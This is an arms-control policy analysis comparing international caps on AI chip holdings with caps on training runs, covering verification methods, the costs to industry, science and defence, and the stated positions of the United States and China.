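Nuclear treaties show that states can count weapons without revealing where all of them are. Under New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear forces, the United States and Russia exchanged figures for their missiles, bombers and warheads twice a year, base by base. During visits, inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads, which were covered to hide their design. Each side also counted the other's missile submarines, while their positions at sea stayed secret. But the arrangement depended on political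 relations. Russia suspended its part in the transparency process in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*.

Harack and colleagues sketch a similar scheme for chips. Both sides would inspect a data centre built inside a standard shipping container, seal it and fit it with tamper sensors. The owner could then move it anywhere, and it would keep sending evidence over the owner's network that the seal was intact and the chips were being used within the rules. If a container stopped sending evidence for longer than an agreed time, the owner would have to bring it in for inspection.

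They call the idea "highly speculative" and describe a way to defeat it. A rival could set off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake, note exactly when each container's sensors registered it, and work out the containers' locations from a few such events. Shielding and less precise sensors would reduce the risk but not remove it. A broken chip would also require a trip back to the inspection facility or permanently reduce capacity. If each container held 100 H100s, 20,000 chips would fill 200 containers.

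A workload check using sealed containers could reveal less about a secret site than an in-person chip count. The common view that chip counts reveal less than workload checks therefore holds when the site is public and the work is the valuable secret, but it can fail when the site itself is secret. Public sites hold far more of the hardware, since most of the world's AI chips are in commercial data centres, but governments would probably fight hardest over inspections of secret sites.

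### Managed access

For classified sites that rivals already know about, the closest precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of a site in another member's territory, and the accused state may not refuse. It may, however, manage the inspectors' access by removing sensitive papers, covering equipment, logging off computers and having inspectors choose rooms at random instead of seeing them all. It can also limit sample analysis to checking for banned chemicals. Scher and colleagues model their own challenge inspections on this procedure.

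Managed access works well for counting chips. A military could cover the screens and labels, and inspectors could still count the servers and open a few at random. It works badly for inspecting workloads, because the evidence is in the computers that the host would switch off. Unlike a banned chemical, which leaves traces on a factory's pipes, a training run leaves its traces in stored data.

The chemical procedure has also had little testing, since no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. For AI, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now. It also describes a four-level scale for AI audits, whose highest level includes short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. The researchers who devised the scale judged this level not yet feasible.

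### Checks that return only yes or no

A sensor at a Soviet missile factory is the best precedent for checks that reveal only compliance. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting missile sites anywhere at any time, then decided it could not accept such inspections itself, because Soviet inspectors would see its stealth technology and industrial processes. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, American inspectors instead monitored one factory with a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type, without revealing the details of permitted missiles. Both sides accepted that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

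For AI, software would serve as the sensor. The developer would submit its training records, and the inspectors would submit their tests, to a computer that neither side could read from. Both sides would review the program beforehand, and it would output one answer. This setup relies on confidential computing, a feature of recent chips, including the H100, that hides data from whoever operates the machine.

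The feature works commercially, but nobody has shown that it can resist a government with physical access to the hardware. Harack and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. Zero-knowledge proofs, which mathematically prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, would not rely on the hardware, but they need far too much computation to use at scale. Cankaya and colleagues' boundary device would supply trustworthy records of what entered and left a data centre, but it would not determine whether the recorded work obeys the rules.

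With ten yes-or-no questions of their own choosing, an inspector could determine the size of a training run between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP to within 1%. The inspector would first ask whether the run exceeded 10^25.5 FLOP, then halve the remaining range on a logarithmic scale with each question. A treaty would therefore have to set the questions in advance. A run cap needs only one question about size for each model, so it suits this kind of inspection better than rules about what a model can do.

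Human experts could handle cases that the software got wrong, but nobody can erase their memories afterward. Harack and colleagues suggest letting an assessor see the sensitive files and send out only a yes or no. In the most sensitive cases, the assessor might then have to live in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most situations. There is a precedent for inspection without such isolation, since Microsoft and Huawei already let governments read source code in tightly controlled rooms. That code belongs to products on sale, though, and is probably less sensitive than an unreleased military model.

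### A neutral data centre

Neither side would want the computer that runs these checks to be in the other's territory. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre in a neutral country, where nothing would enter or leave without the consent of both parties. Each could keep the right to wipe or destroy the machines if the other tried to seize them. The inspectors also have secrets to protect, because a test for dangerous weapons knowledge would itself contain some of that knowledge.

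The host would gain little power over the parties, especially if several countries had such centres. Governments could also move part of their ordinary computing there, which would make their promises more credible because they would lose access to it if they left the treaty.

Neutral data centres remain a proposal. Harack and colleagues think that construction could start at once but that the main security problems have no publicly known robust solution. A successful spy would find both sides' most sensitive files in one building. Several of Harack and colleagues' verification plans depend on neutral data centres, which they describe as a major crux for the future of AI verification.

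### Separate sites and exemptions

Governments could reduce the problem by keeping classified work out of the buildings that inspectors visit. The United States already does some of this. An Air Force contractor quoted by Tom's Hardware said the more sensitive government cloud work stays in U.S. facilities, though contractors' data may have been at the struck Gulf sites.

Harack and colleagues suggest that states train models only in large, known data centres open to inspection, and use hidden containers only to run finished models. A state that broke the agreement would put its training sites at risk of attack while its military systems stayed hidden, so neither side would gain much by striking first. The proposal assumes that only training shifts the balance of power, which is less plausible now that running a model for longer can substitute for some training and reinforcement learning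 looks much like ordinary use.

Under the 2015 Iran deal, inspectors watched reactors and centrifuge plants closely, but their routine monitoring left out military sites, including the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman defend this, arguing that Iran might have refused a fully transparent deal. The omission was tolerable partly because a bomb also needs enriched uranium, which inspectors tracked elsewhere. An exempt data centre, however, could do an entire forbidden training run by itself.

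Under a cap on training runs, an exemption for classified computing would need its own ceiling. Harack and colleagues ask how much a rival should worry if inspectors can perfectly verify 80% of a state's hardware and see nothing of the rest. If the state has a million H100s, the unseen 200,000 could do about 2.5×10^27 FLOP in a year, 25 times a run cap of 10^26. A holdings cap could allow the same exemption more easily, because the 200,000 chips count towards the total whatever they are used for.

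The ceiling would have to be about 8,000 H100s to keep an exempt site from reaching 10^26 FLOP within a year. That might satisfy an intelligence agency, since 8,000 chips could run about 32,000 agents at four per chip. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling would be 80 chips, which no major military is likely to accept. Inspectors would check the ceiling by subtracting the number of chips they had counted from the number factories had delivered, so rivals would still learn roughly how much classified computing the state had.

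*Verifying International Agreements on AI* takes a related approach, restricting monitoring to uses of thousands of chips over several months, partly to protect sensitive information. Two thousand H100s running at 40% of peak do about 6×10^24 FLOP in three months. Monitoring only at that scale would exclude most small classified systems and would suit a run cap of 10^25 FLOP or more, but it could not enforce Scher and colleagues' lower cap.

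## Costs to business, science and defence

A limit on computing power would harm even a state with no secrets to protect. A cap on chip holdings would take capacity away from everyone who uses AI chips, including advertisers and hospitals. A cap on training runs would directly stop only a small share of the work those chips do, but everyone would go without the models those runs would have produced.

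### How developers divide their computing power

The final training run, which produces the model a company releases, accounts for a small part of a developer's spending on computing for research and development (R&D). Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D computing in 2024, and only 9.6% of it on final runs. The rest went to experiments, training data generated by other models, and models that OpenAI never released. They also found small shares at two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai (12.3%) and MiniMax (22.6%), which published their spending when they listed on the stock market.

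The table adds inference for the two developers with the best public figures. OpenAI's 2024 inference spending of $1.8 billion comes from press reports collected by Epoch AI. Its even split for 2025 comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The Anthropic figures come from its share prospectus, and some are estimates from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

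| Developer and period | Final training runs | Other R&D and internal use | Serving users |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 7% | 66% | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 5%, if the 2024 share of R&D held | about 45% | about 50% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | not disclosed | at least 66%, including final runs | at most 34%, including free users |

The biggest developers also use less than half of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI total 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 38% of the 16 million then running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) lists likely uses for the rest, including smaller language-model companies, image generation, robotics, and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social networks.

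If final training runs take 5% of the five developers' computing, they occupy about 2% of the world's working AI chips. If R&D takes 66% of that computing, and final runs take the same share of R&D as at MiniMax, they occupy about 6%. A run cap that stopped all these runs would directly affect 2% to 6% of AI computing, while a holdings cap would affect all of it.

These are shares of spending. Final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher, because engineers keep chips busier in a final run than in experiments. A low cap would also restrict some experiments. At the $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume, a run of 10^24 FLOP costs $1–2 million, and OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on R&D outside its final runs in 2024. Nobody has published how much of that went into single runs above 10^24 FLOP, but almost certainly none went into runs above 10^27.

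### What businesses would lose

Demand for inference is growing fast. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. Nearly 12,000 organisations now spend at least $100,000 a year with the company, up from fewer than 1,000 a year ago, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* in the Hindustan Times. Anthropic told investors that customers want more computing than it can supply, so a holdings cap would worsen an existing shortage. Epoch AI reported in May that rental prices for AI chips had risen about 30% this year.

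Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together plan $720–740 billion of capital spending in 2026, though some of it is not for AI (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). A cap on chip holdings at or below current levels would make much of this spending pointless, except to replace old chips.

Existing contracts would complicate the change. Anthropic has agreed to buy or rent roughly $800 billion of computing capacity, some of it into 2036. Its deals with Google and Amazon commit it to paying at least $224 billion in total, whether or not it uses the chips. If a treaty stopped the chips from being switched on, either Anthropic would pay for capacity it couldn't use or its suppliers would lose the money, and both sides would probably ask their governments for compensation.

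Some companies might welcome a limit, however. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* calculates that five large technology firms spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in one quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations generated. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that four of them lost almost $900 billion in market value after publishing their quarterly results. A limit that applied to all of them would let each spend less without falling behind, much as the naval treaties spared governments the cost of new battleships. Chip makers, construction firms and the technology firms' customers would still lose. None of the 180 technology executives at large American companies in the PYMNTS survey planned to cut their AI budget.

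A run cap would leave all these chips and contracts in place. It might raise developers' profits at first. Tom's Hardware identifies R&D as the main source of Anthropic's operating loss, and a company that could not train a larger model would have less reason to experiment and could use the chips for paying customers instead.

The cost of a run cap would come later, as customers went without better models. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model, released in September, cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. A customer who had to stay with the older model would spend about 67% more for the same work. It is unclear how much of this saving a run cap would prevent, because Anthropic has not disclosed how much computation went into training Opus 5.5, and methods would continue to improve under a cap. Developers could also legally make up some of the loss. Ansari cites four techniques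 for reaching frontier capabilities below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a trained model, and spending more computation on each answer. Each technique would reduce the cost of a run cap to business but also make the cap less effective.

### A country with two million chips

Suppose a country has 2 million H100-equivalents and divides them roughly as the world does. Frontier developers use 40% of them, or 800,000, with 400,000 for inference and 40,000 for final training runs. Everyone else uses the remaining 1.2 million. The government accepts either a holdings cap of 1 million or a run cap that stops all the final runs. The table shows three ways of dividing the cuts under the holdings cap.

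| Use | Chips today | Holdings cap, equal cuts | Holdings cap, research protected | Holdings cap, research cut first | Run cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 40,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Other frontier R&D | 360,000 | 180,000 | 360,000 | 0 | 360,000 |
| Frontier inference | 400,000 | 200,000 | 150,000 | 250,000 | 440,000 |
| All other uses | 1,200,000 | 600,000 | 450,000 | 750,000 | 1,200,000 |

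If a limit on chip holdings cuts all uses equally, the country loses 200,000 chips used for frontier inference, enough to run about 800,000 agents at four per chip. Even if the government gives up all frontier research first, the country still loses 600,000 agents. Under a cap on training runs, it gains 160,000 agents, because the chips that did the final training runs can serve customers.

Renting the million lost chips for a year would cost $13–26 billion at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, compared with $0.5–1 billion for the 40,000 chips used for final runs. Users would lose more than the rental cost. Anthropic earned almost $7 of revenue for every dollar it spent serving customers in the first half of 2026. However, firms facing a shortage would drop their least valuable work first, so they would lose less than this average.

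The gap narrows when better models are taken into account. If a new generation does each task with 40% less computation, the 400,000 chips used for frontier inference could do as much work as 667,000 do now. Under the run cap, with the old model, the country would have the equivalent of 440,000 chips and forgo 227,000. Under the holdings cap, with the new model and equal cuts to all uses, it would have the equivalent of 333,000 and forgo 334,000. Users of frontier models could therefore lose about two-thirds as much from missing one generation as from losing half the chips. This estimate is pessimistic about the run cap because it assumes that the cap blocks the whole improvement. The other 1.2 million chips would lose little under the run cap.

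Both costs grow over time. If the country's chip stock would otherwise have grown 2.6-fold in a year, in line with recent world growth, the million-chip cap would leave it with about a fifth of the 5.2 million chips it would have had. People would still get better AI services than today if models became cheaper to run, but businesses in countries outside the treaty would see a much bigger improvement.

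### Science models against the thresholds

Most scientific models take far less computation to train than the chatbots the caps target. *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* (2026) reconstructs the training computation of published brain-scan models, the largest of which took 2.1×10^20 FLOP. Google DeepMind's weather model GraphCast trained for about four weeks on 32 of Google's fourth-generation TPUs, which comes to at most 2×10^22 FLOP at full speed. A materials-science group with 100 H100s would need about 290 days at 40% of peak to reach 10^24 FLOP.

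Biology has the largest scientific models. Arc Institute's Evo 2 was trained on about 9 trillion nucleotides, the letters of DNA. Its training took about 2.2×10^24 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, which is six times the number of parameters (40 billion for the largest version) times the amount of training data. Nvidia reports that Evo 2 was trained on 2,048 H100s, which would need about a month to do that much computation at 40% of their peak speed.

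The table also includes two language models meant to serve national or public needs, since governments tend to defend these on similar grounds.

| Model | Purpose | Training FLOP | Under Scher and colleagues' draft | Share of a 10^25 cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainLM-111M | Brain scans | 2.1×10^20 | No approval needed | 0.002% |
| GraphCast | Weather | at most 2×10^22 | Close to the approval line | at most 0.2% |
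| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Proteins | 6×10^23 | Needs approval | 6% |
| Evo 2 | DNA | about 2.2×10^24 | Banned | 22% |
| Thomson-1.0-Large | National AI | 4.6×10^23 | Banned as post-training | 5% |
| Planned model for Brazil or Mexico | Public services | 3×10^24 | Banned | 30% |

None of these models would break a cap of 10^25 FLOP or come near one of 10^27, but a successor to Evo 2 with five times the computation would break the lower cap. Specialised models that predict protein structures, such as AlphaFold, have even more room. Epoch AI finds that they use about a tenth as much training computation as the top protein language models. The xTrimoPGLM figure comes from Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*.

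The 10^24 FLOP cap, by contrast, would forbid some models that don't try to match the frontier. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) budgets 3×10^24 FLOP for one that could handle education, legal reasoning and local languages in Brazil or Mexico. *Thomson* (2026) describes a model trained with 4.6×10^23 FLOP, which is below the cap, but its developers continued the training of an existing model, and Scher and colleagues would allow only 10^23 FLOP for that. Two stages account for 85% of the computation, so at least one of them exceeds the lower limit even if inspectors count each separately.

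Restrictions on methods might harm science more than the cap itself. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, inspectors would check that runs needing approval use only approved techniques, for example from a published list. Evo 2 uses a new design that Nvidia says trains significantly faster than a transformer. The draft's research restrictions are meant to prevent this kind of efficiency gain, so even a smaller version of Evo 2 might fail inspection.

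Scientists might lose less from a ban on large models than the models' size suggests. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that purpose-built tools still outperform large foundation models on specific biological tasks, and that the large models perform poorly on cases unlike their training data. Scientists who rely on general-purpose models for programming or mathematics would lose out, as other users would, if those models stopped improving.

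A cap on chip holdings would make every scientific model more expensive, though it would ban none of them. A training run the size of Evo 2's takes about 1.5 million chip-hours, which cost $2.3–4.6 million. Another 30% rise in rental prices would add $0.7–1.4 million, and universities have less money than search companies to bid for chips.

### Defence

Military and intelligence agencies publish little about their computing, but much of it uses commercial models and clouds. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A company that spent the full $200 million on renting chips could run between 7,600 and 15,000 H100s for a year. In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for American government customers, including agencies that do top-secret work, and planned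 to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 1.9 gigawatts. At the same ratio, Amazon's addition could hold around 1.2 million, though civilian agencies would use some of them.

A holdings cap would probably do little harm to armed forces in peacetime, since a government can put its own needs first. If the military in the two-million-chip country kept all 100,000 of the chips it used, civilian users would have to cut their use by 53% instead of 50%. The cap would harm the military more in a war, when it might want to take over commercial data centres, which would hold half as many chips. Amazon's planned government capacity alone would exceed that country's whole allowance, so under a tight cap the United States would have to choose between public agencies and business.

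Under a run cap, defence agencies would lose the improvements that commercial developers would have made and some of their ability to adapt existing models. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, an agency could use only 10^23 FLOP to train a commercial model further on classified data, which 2,000 H100s would reach in about a day and a half. Rivals under the same cap would have the same difficulty, so the military loss depends mostly on whether they comply. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", which would make it a greater loss for American defence planners than for Chinese ones.

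### Operators who never train a model

A cap on training runs that stops a few dozen companies would still require inspections of thousands of others. Scher and colleagues' 16-chip threshold would cover operators that use their chips only to answer customers' questions or recommend videos, because the same chips could be used for training.

In the two-million-chip country, the hardware would cost about $60 billion at $30,000 per chip. Monitoring a run cap would cost $0.6–6 billion if it met the target of 1–10% of hardware cost in the working draft of a monitoring system discussed earlier. Operators who do no frontier work would bear 60% of that, which could be more than the $0.5–1 billion a year of computing used by the final runs that the cap forbids.

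Monitoring only the largest uses of chips would spare many of these operators, but it could not enforce a 10^24 cap. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that monitoring could also help chip makers sell more abroad. If the United States could check how buyers use its best chips, it might not need to refuse sales to whole countries.

### Exemptions, allowances and slower growth

Drafters of run caps usually answer the scientific objection with exemptions, such as the approvals for larger application-specific runs in Scher and colleagues' draft. But specific and general models are hardest to tell apart in biology, where the strict cap is most restrictive. Epoch AI classes Evo 2 as general-purpose, alongside the large language models. Governments have also treated biology as more dangerous than other fields. The rescinded American executive order set its reporting threshold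 for models trained mainly on biological sequences at 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of its general threshold.

Exemptions work badly with a cap on chip holdings. An H100 in a hospital can train a forbidden model as well as one anywhere else, so inspectors would have to check what exempt chips were doing, which a holdings cap otherwise makes unnecessary. A government could instead reserve part of its national allowance for public uses. If the example country set aside 5% of its million chips for hospitals and universities, those 50,000 chips could do nearly 300 runs the size of Evo 2 in a year, and foreign inspectors would still only have to count chips.

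Tradable allowances would reduce the loss from a holdings cap further. The United States began limiting sulphur dioxide from power stations this way in 1995, by giving each plant permits that it could sell. Suppose an advertising company and a group of hospitals each have 100,000 chips, and the government halves the total. Each chip is worth $1 an hour to the company and $4 an hour to the hospitals. If both give up half their chips, the country loses about $2.2 billion a year. If the hospitals can buy the company's permits, the company gives up all its chips, the hospitals keep theirs, and the loss is about $0.9 billion. States would probably have to forbid sales across borders, or the richest states could buy everyone else's share.

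Trading does not work for run caps, because two developers with rights to 10^26 FLOP each could combine them for one run of 2×10^26. Adjustable thresholds are a better remedy. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* argues that regulators should be able to revise thresholds quickly, and cites the European Commission's power to update the EU's FLOP threshold without a full vote in Parliament. The paper focuses on thresholds that become too loose, but regulators could use the same power to raise a cap if runs just below it proved harmless.

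States could also limit how fast their chip stocks grow. If the example country limited growth to 30% a year, it would have 2.6 million chips after one year and 3.4 million after two, compared with 5.2 million and 13.5 million at recent growth rates. Nobody would have to switch off a working chip, so current users would keep their service. The cost would fall mainly on developers with contracts for hardware they could not install, and on chip makers, because the country would add a net 0.6 million chips in the first year instead of 3.2 million. A growth limit would not reduce the existing stock, and 2 million H100s could still finish a 10^26 FLOP run in about a day and a half.

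## Which limit states would accept

How much a limit would burden a state depends on how many chips that state already has, so states are unlikely to agree on which limit is less burdensome. As of early December 2026, no government seems to have said whether it would rather limit chip holdings or training runs. Any guess at their preferences has to be based on their interests, their reactions to earlier limits, and what officials have said about AI agreements in general.

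### Reasons to prefer a run cap

One argument is that states would prefer run caps because a run cap binds few companies, sets no ratio between countries, and leaves chips free for civilian work.

A cap of 10^27 FLOP on training runs would stop only a handful of companies, and most countries have none of them. But those companies are rich and well connected in the countries whose consent matters most. Barnett lists company influence among the things that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. He considers that influence reversible but thinks society's dependence on AI would be difficult to reverse. That dependence would turn voters against a cap on chip holdings more than against a cap on training runs, because people depend on running models rather than on training larger ones.

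A run cap sets the same limit for every state, so it avoids the ranking that broke the naval treaties. The parties could still disagree over other numbers, such as how many inspections to allow. According to Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year in early 1963 to verify a nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Daley regards both figures as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive inspection. Governments could similarly cap AI training runs in commercial data centres and leave out military ones.

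Under a cap on training runs, chips would keep their civilian value but could also be used to break the cap. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips first. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for four institutions to govern AI, argues that state-of-the-art chips are hard to stockpile. Both could be right, since a chip bought in 2026 will be far from state of the art in 2030 but could still train a dangerous model if algorithms keep improving.

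### Reasons to prefer a holdings cap

States might instead prefer a holdings cap because it is easier to check, reveals less, and slows a breakout.

Chips are easier to count than training runs are to measure, but counting errors would hurt the weaker state more. If inspectors could not rule out 500,000 hidden chips in either country, they would be unsure of 5% of the leader's stock of 10 million but 50% of its rival's stock of 1 million. The leader would demand much closer inspection of its rival than the rival would need of the leader, and the rival would probably resent this.

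A chip count also does not expose a developer's code or data. But Daley argues that inspectors should be able to separate proof of compliance from everything else they might learn, which he calls filterability, and a chip count makes this hard. Software might one day let inspectors verify that a training run obeyed a cap without learning anything else, but a chip count has to establish a state's total computing capacity, the fact a rival's military planners would most like to know.

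Daley adds that a series of individually harmless reports can reveal more than any one of them. For example, a rival could use records of chip outages to judge how reliable a country's computing base is, and could store them for better analysis later. Better AI would therefore improve both monitoring and spying, and states might refuse access because monitors could learn too much from it.

A holdings cap does little to slow a breakout unless the cap is very low. If a state with 10 million H100s had to give up half of them, a forbidden run of 10^26 FLOP would take it 14 hours instead of seven.

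### Ten million chips against one million

Suppose a leader has 10 million H100s and a challenger has 1 million. An equal cap could limit each to 1 million, and a proportional cap could require each to give up half. A cap of 10^26 FLOP per training run would not require either to give up chips.

The last column of the table combines two advantages, one in the largest run each side could do in 90 days at 40% of peak speed and the other in how much computation each can use per task. The second is converted with Ord's rule of thumb, under which a tenfold difference counts as about fivefold. The column assumes both sides handle the same number of tasks.

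| Limit | Leader's chips | Challenger's chips | Leader's largest run (FLOP) | Challenger's largest run (FLOP) | Leader's combined advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 million | 1 million | 3.1×10^28 | 3.1×10^27 | 50 times |
| Equal cap | 1 million | 1 million | 3.1×10^27 | 3.1×10^27 | none |
| Proportional cap | 5 million | 500,000 | 1.5×10^28 | 1.5×10^27 | 50 times |
| Run cap | 10 million | 1 million | 10^26 | 10^26 | 5 times |

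The run cap falls between the two holdings caps. It removes the leader's advantage in training but not its advantage in running models, so each side gets something. The figure of 5 is no more reliable than Ord's rule. The order of the options is more reliable, because it depends only on which advantages each limit removes.

Under the equal cap, the leader would lose 9 million chips, which would cost $118–237 billion a year to rent at $1.50 to $3 an hour each. Under the proportional cap, it would lose 5 million, which would cost $66–131 billion a year to rent at the same rates, and the challenger would lose a tenth as many.

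Negotiators could choose other formulas. If each side gave up 500,000 chips, the leader's advantage would widen from 10 to 1 to 19 to 1. Under the 5 to 3 ratio that Japan accepted in 1922, if the challenger kept its million chips, the leader could keep only 1.67 million and would have to give up 83% of its stock. An equal cap of 10 million would require no cuts from the leader at first and would let the challenger expand to ten times its current stock, if it could get the chips.

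### Why equality makes an agreement harder to keep

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives a reason to think an equal cap would be fragile, even though it looks fairest. Gan models a leader and a follower six months behind that both agree to pause. Either can resume in secret. If the other finds out in time, it restarts too, and the race resumes.

Gan assigns each country a value of 2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for cheating undetected and 1.0 for an open race. Leaving out the cost of monitoring, which a country pays either way, it will comply if

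2.5 ≥ (1 − e^(−m×w)) × 1.0 + e^(−m×w) × 3.2

The intensity of monitoring, m, is the expected number of discoveries a month when a country is cheating. The window, w, is the number of months in which a discovery still comes early enough to matter. The condition holds when m × w is at least 0.383, which means at least a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time.

Each country loses 27 × m from monitoring and gains 1.5 by avoiding the race, so neither will accept an m above about 0.056. That requires a window of at least 6.9 months. The window is 12 months at the start of the pause, but it shrinks because both countries keep adding computing power, which lets a secret programme catch up faster the later it begins. It falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. It reaches the 6.9-month minimum at month 18.9, after which the agreement is no longer worthwhile for either country.

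In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at the assumed cost of monitoring the two countries would never sign an agreement. Halving that cost would make an agreement possible, because the necessary window would shrink to 3.45 months.

A lopsided balance causes a different problem. If the leader expected to win 55% of the control at stake in an open race rather than half, the follower would gain less from restraint, and the agreement would last only until month 10.8. At 60%, it would last until month 2.9. An equal cap on chips would therefore shorten the time each side has to react, while a proportional cap might give the challenger too little reason to comply. Applying these results to chip caps is an inference, since Gan models a pause in development, not a limit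 on hardware.

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and acknowledges that they are not based on evidence, so the month counts are not forecasts. Being overtaken during the pause also counts as a serious loss in the model. In the main example, a leader that ignored the cheating and restarted on schedule would still reach the most advanced AI first.

### What governments have said

American officials have objected more to limits in general than to any particular kind. President Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, his administration's word for AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, said dialogue must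 not drift toward global governance. The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

Vice President Vance was less absolute when asked whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks became intolerable. He said he did not know, because China might not pause as well (AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*). In a rough estimate from Gan's model, a leader six months ahead that paused alone would keep its lead for about 12 months, because most of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader and slows as the gap closes.

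Staff of the leading AI developers published the "Pacing the Frontier" letter on 28 July 2026 (the date given in Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*). According to IFP's summary, more than 1,300 employees asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. They argued that companies were close to fully automating that research and that doing so would pose serious risks. A government could prepare the option to slow down without choosing between limits on chips and limits on training runs.

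So far the US administration has preferred voluntary promises. On 3 December, officials met the companies that had signed its September accord on AI. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and aim to have independent board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027. None of the milestones the White House announced limits computing power.

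China is officially more supportive of safeguards but no more specific about them. President Xi called for them at the White House in September, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). In Shenzhen in November he told Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*. China has been much clearer about hardware. Its commerce ministry called on Washington in early December to stop its unilateral restrictions, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي*.

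Chinese scholars have gone a little further than officials, but they have not taken up either limit. An article from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, describes the two countries as beginning to converge on the importance of AI safety. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* is more critical. It describes Anthropic's staged release of its Mythos model as partly a claim to the moral high ground, and presents the pairing of safety with shared prosperity as China's own contribution. A limit that came with access to technology would fit that view better than a limit alone.

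### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have moved slowly even on easier subjects. Beijing announced an AI dialogue as a formal outcome of the May summit, but Washington at first issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In September both sides confirmed the dialogue and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. The emergency mechanism for such reports was still not operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

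Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither government put this in a written statement. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither side has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding shows that the leaders can agree on a principle, but it is poor evidence that either would accept inspectors.

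Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms-control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He also thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk. The same confidence could rule out a limit because, according to Daley, a state that expects its lead to become permanent has little to gain from monitoring, whereas one that expects to lose its lead would value a warning of what its rival is doing.

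Researchers have made more progress on the technical groundwork. On 24 November the Safe AI Forum published a joint paper, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. It examines how to turn goals for AI governance into concrete claims that the other side can check. Either cap could supply such a claim, for example that no run exceeded 10^26 FLOP or that a country has fewer than 5 million chips. The paper discusses three approaches, based respectively on oversight, technical proofs and infrastructure. Shih and colleagues caution that the methods vary in maturity and need further testing. The paper does not commit either government.

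### Four positions, ranked

The table ranks the three limits from the thought experiment by each state's likely interests. Every ranking is an inference. The last column lists relevant official statements and actions, none of which compares the limits.

| Position | Likely first choice | Second | Last | Official evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-rich leader, such as the United States | Run cap | Proportional cap | Equal cap | Trump rejects outside control, so he would put no limit ahead of all three |
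| Challenger short of chips, such as China | Equal cap | Run cap | Proportional cap | Calls for safeguards and for an end to chip restrictions |
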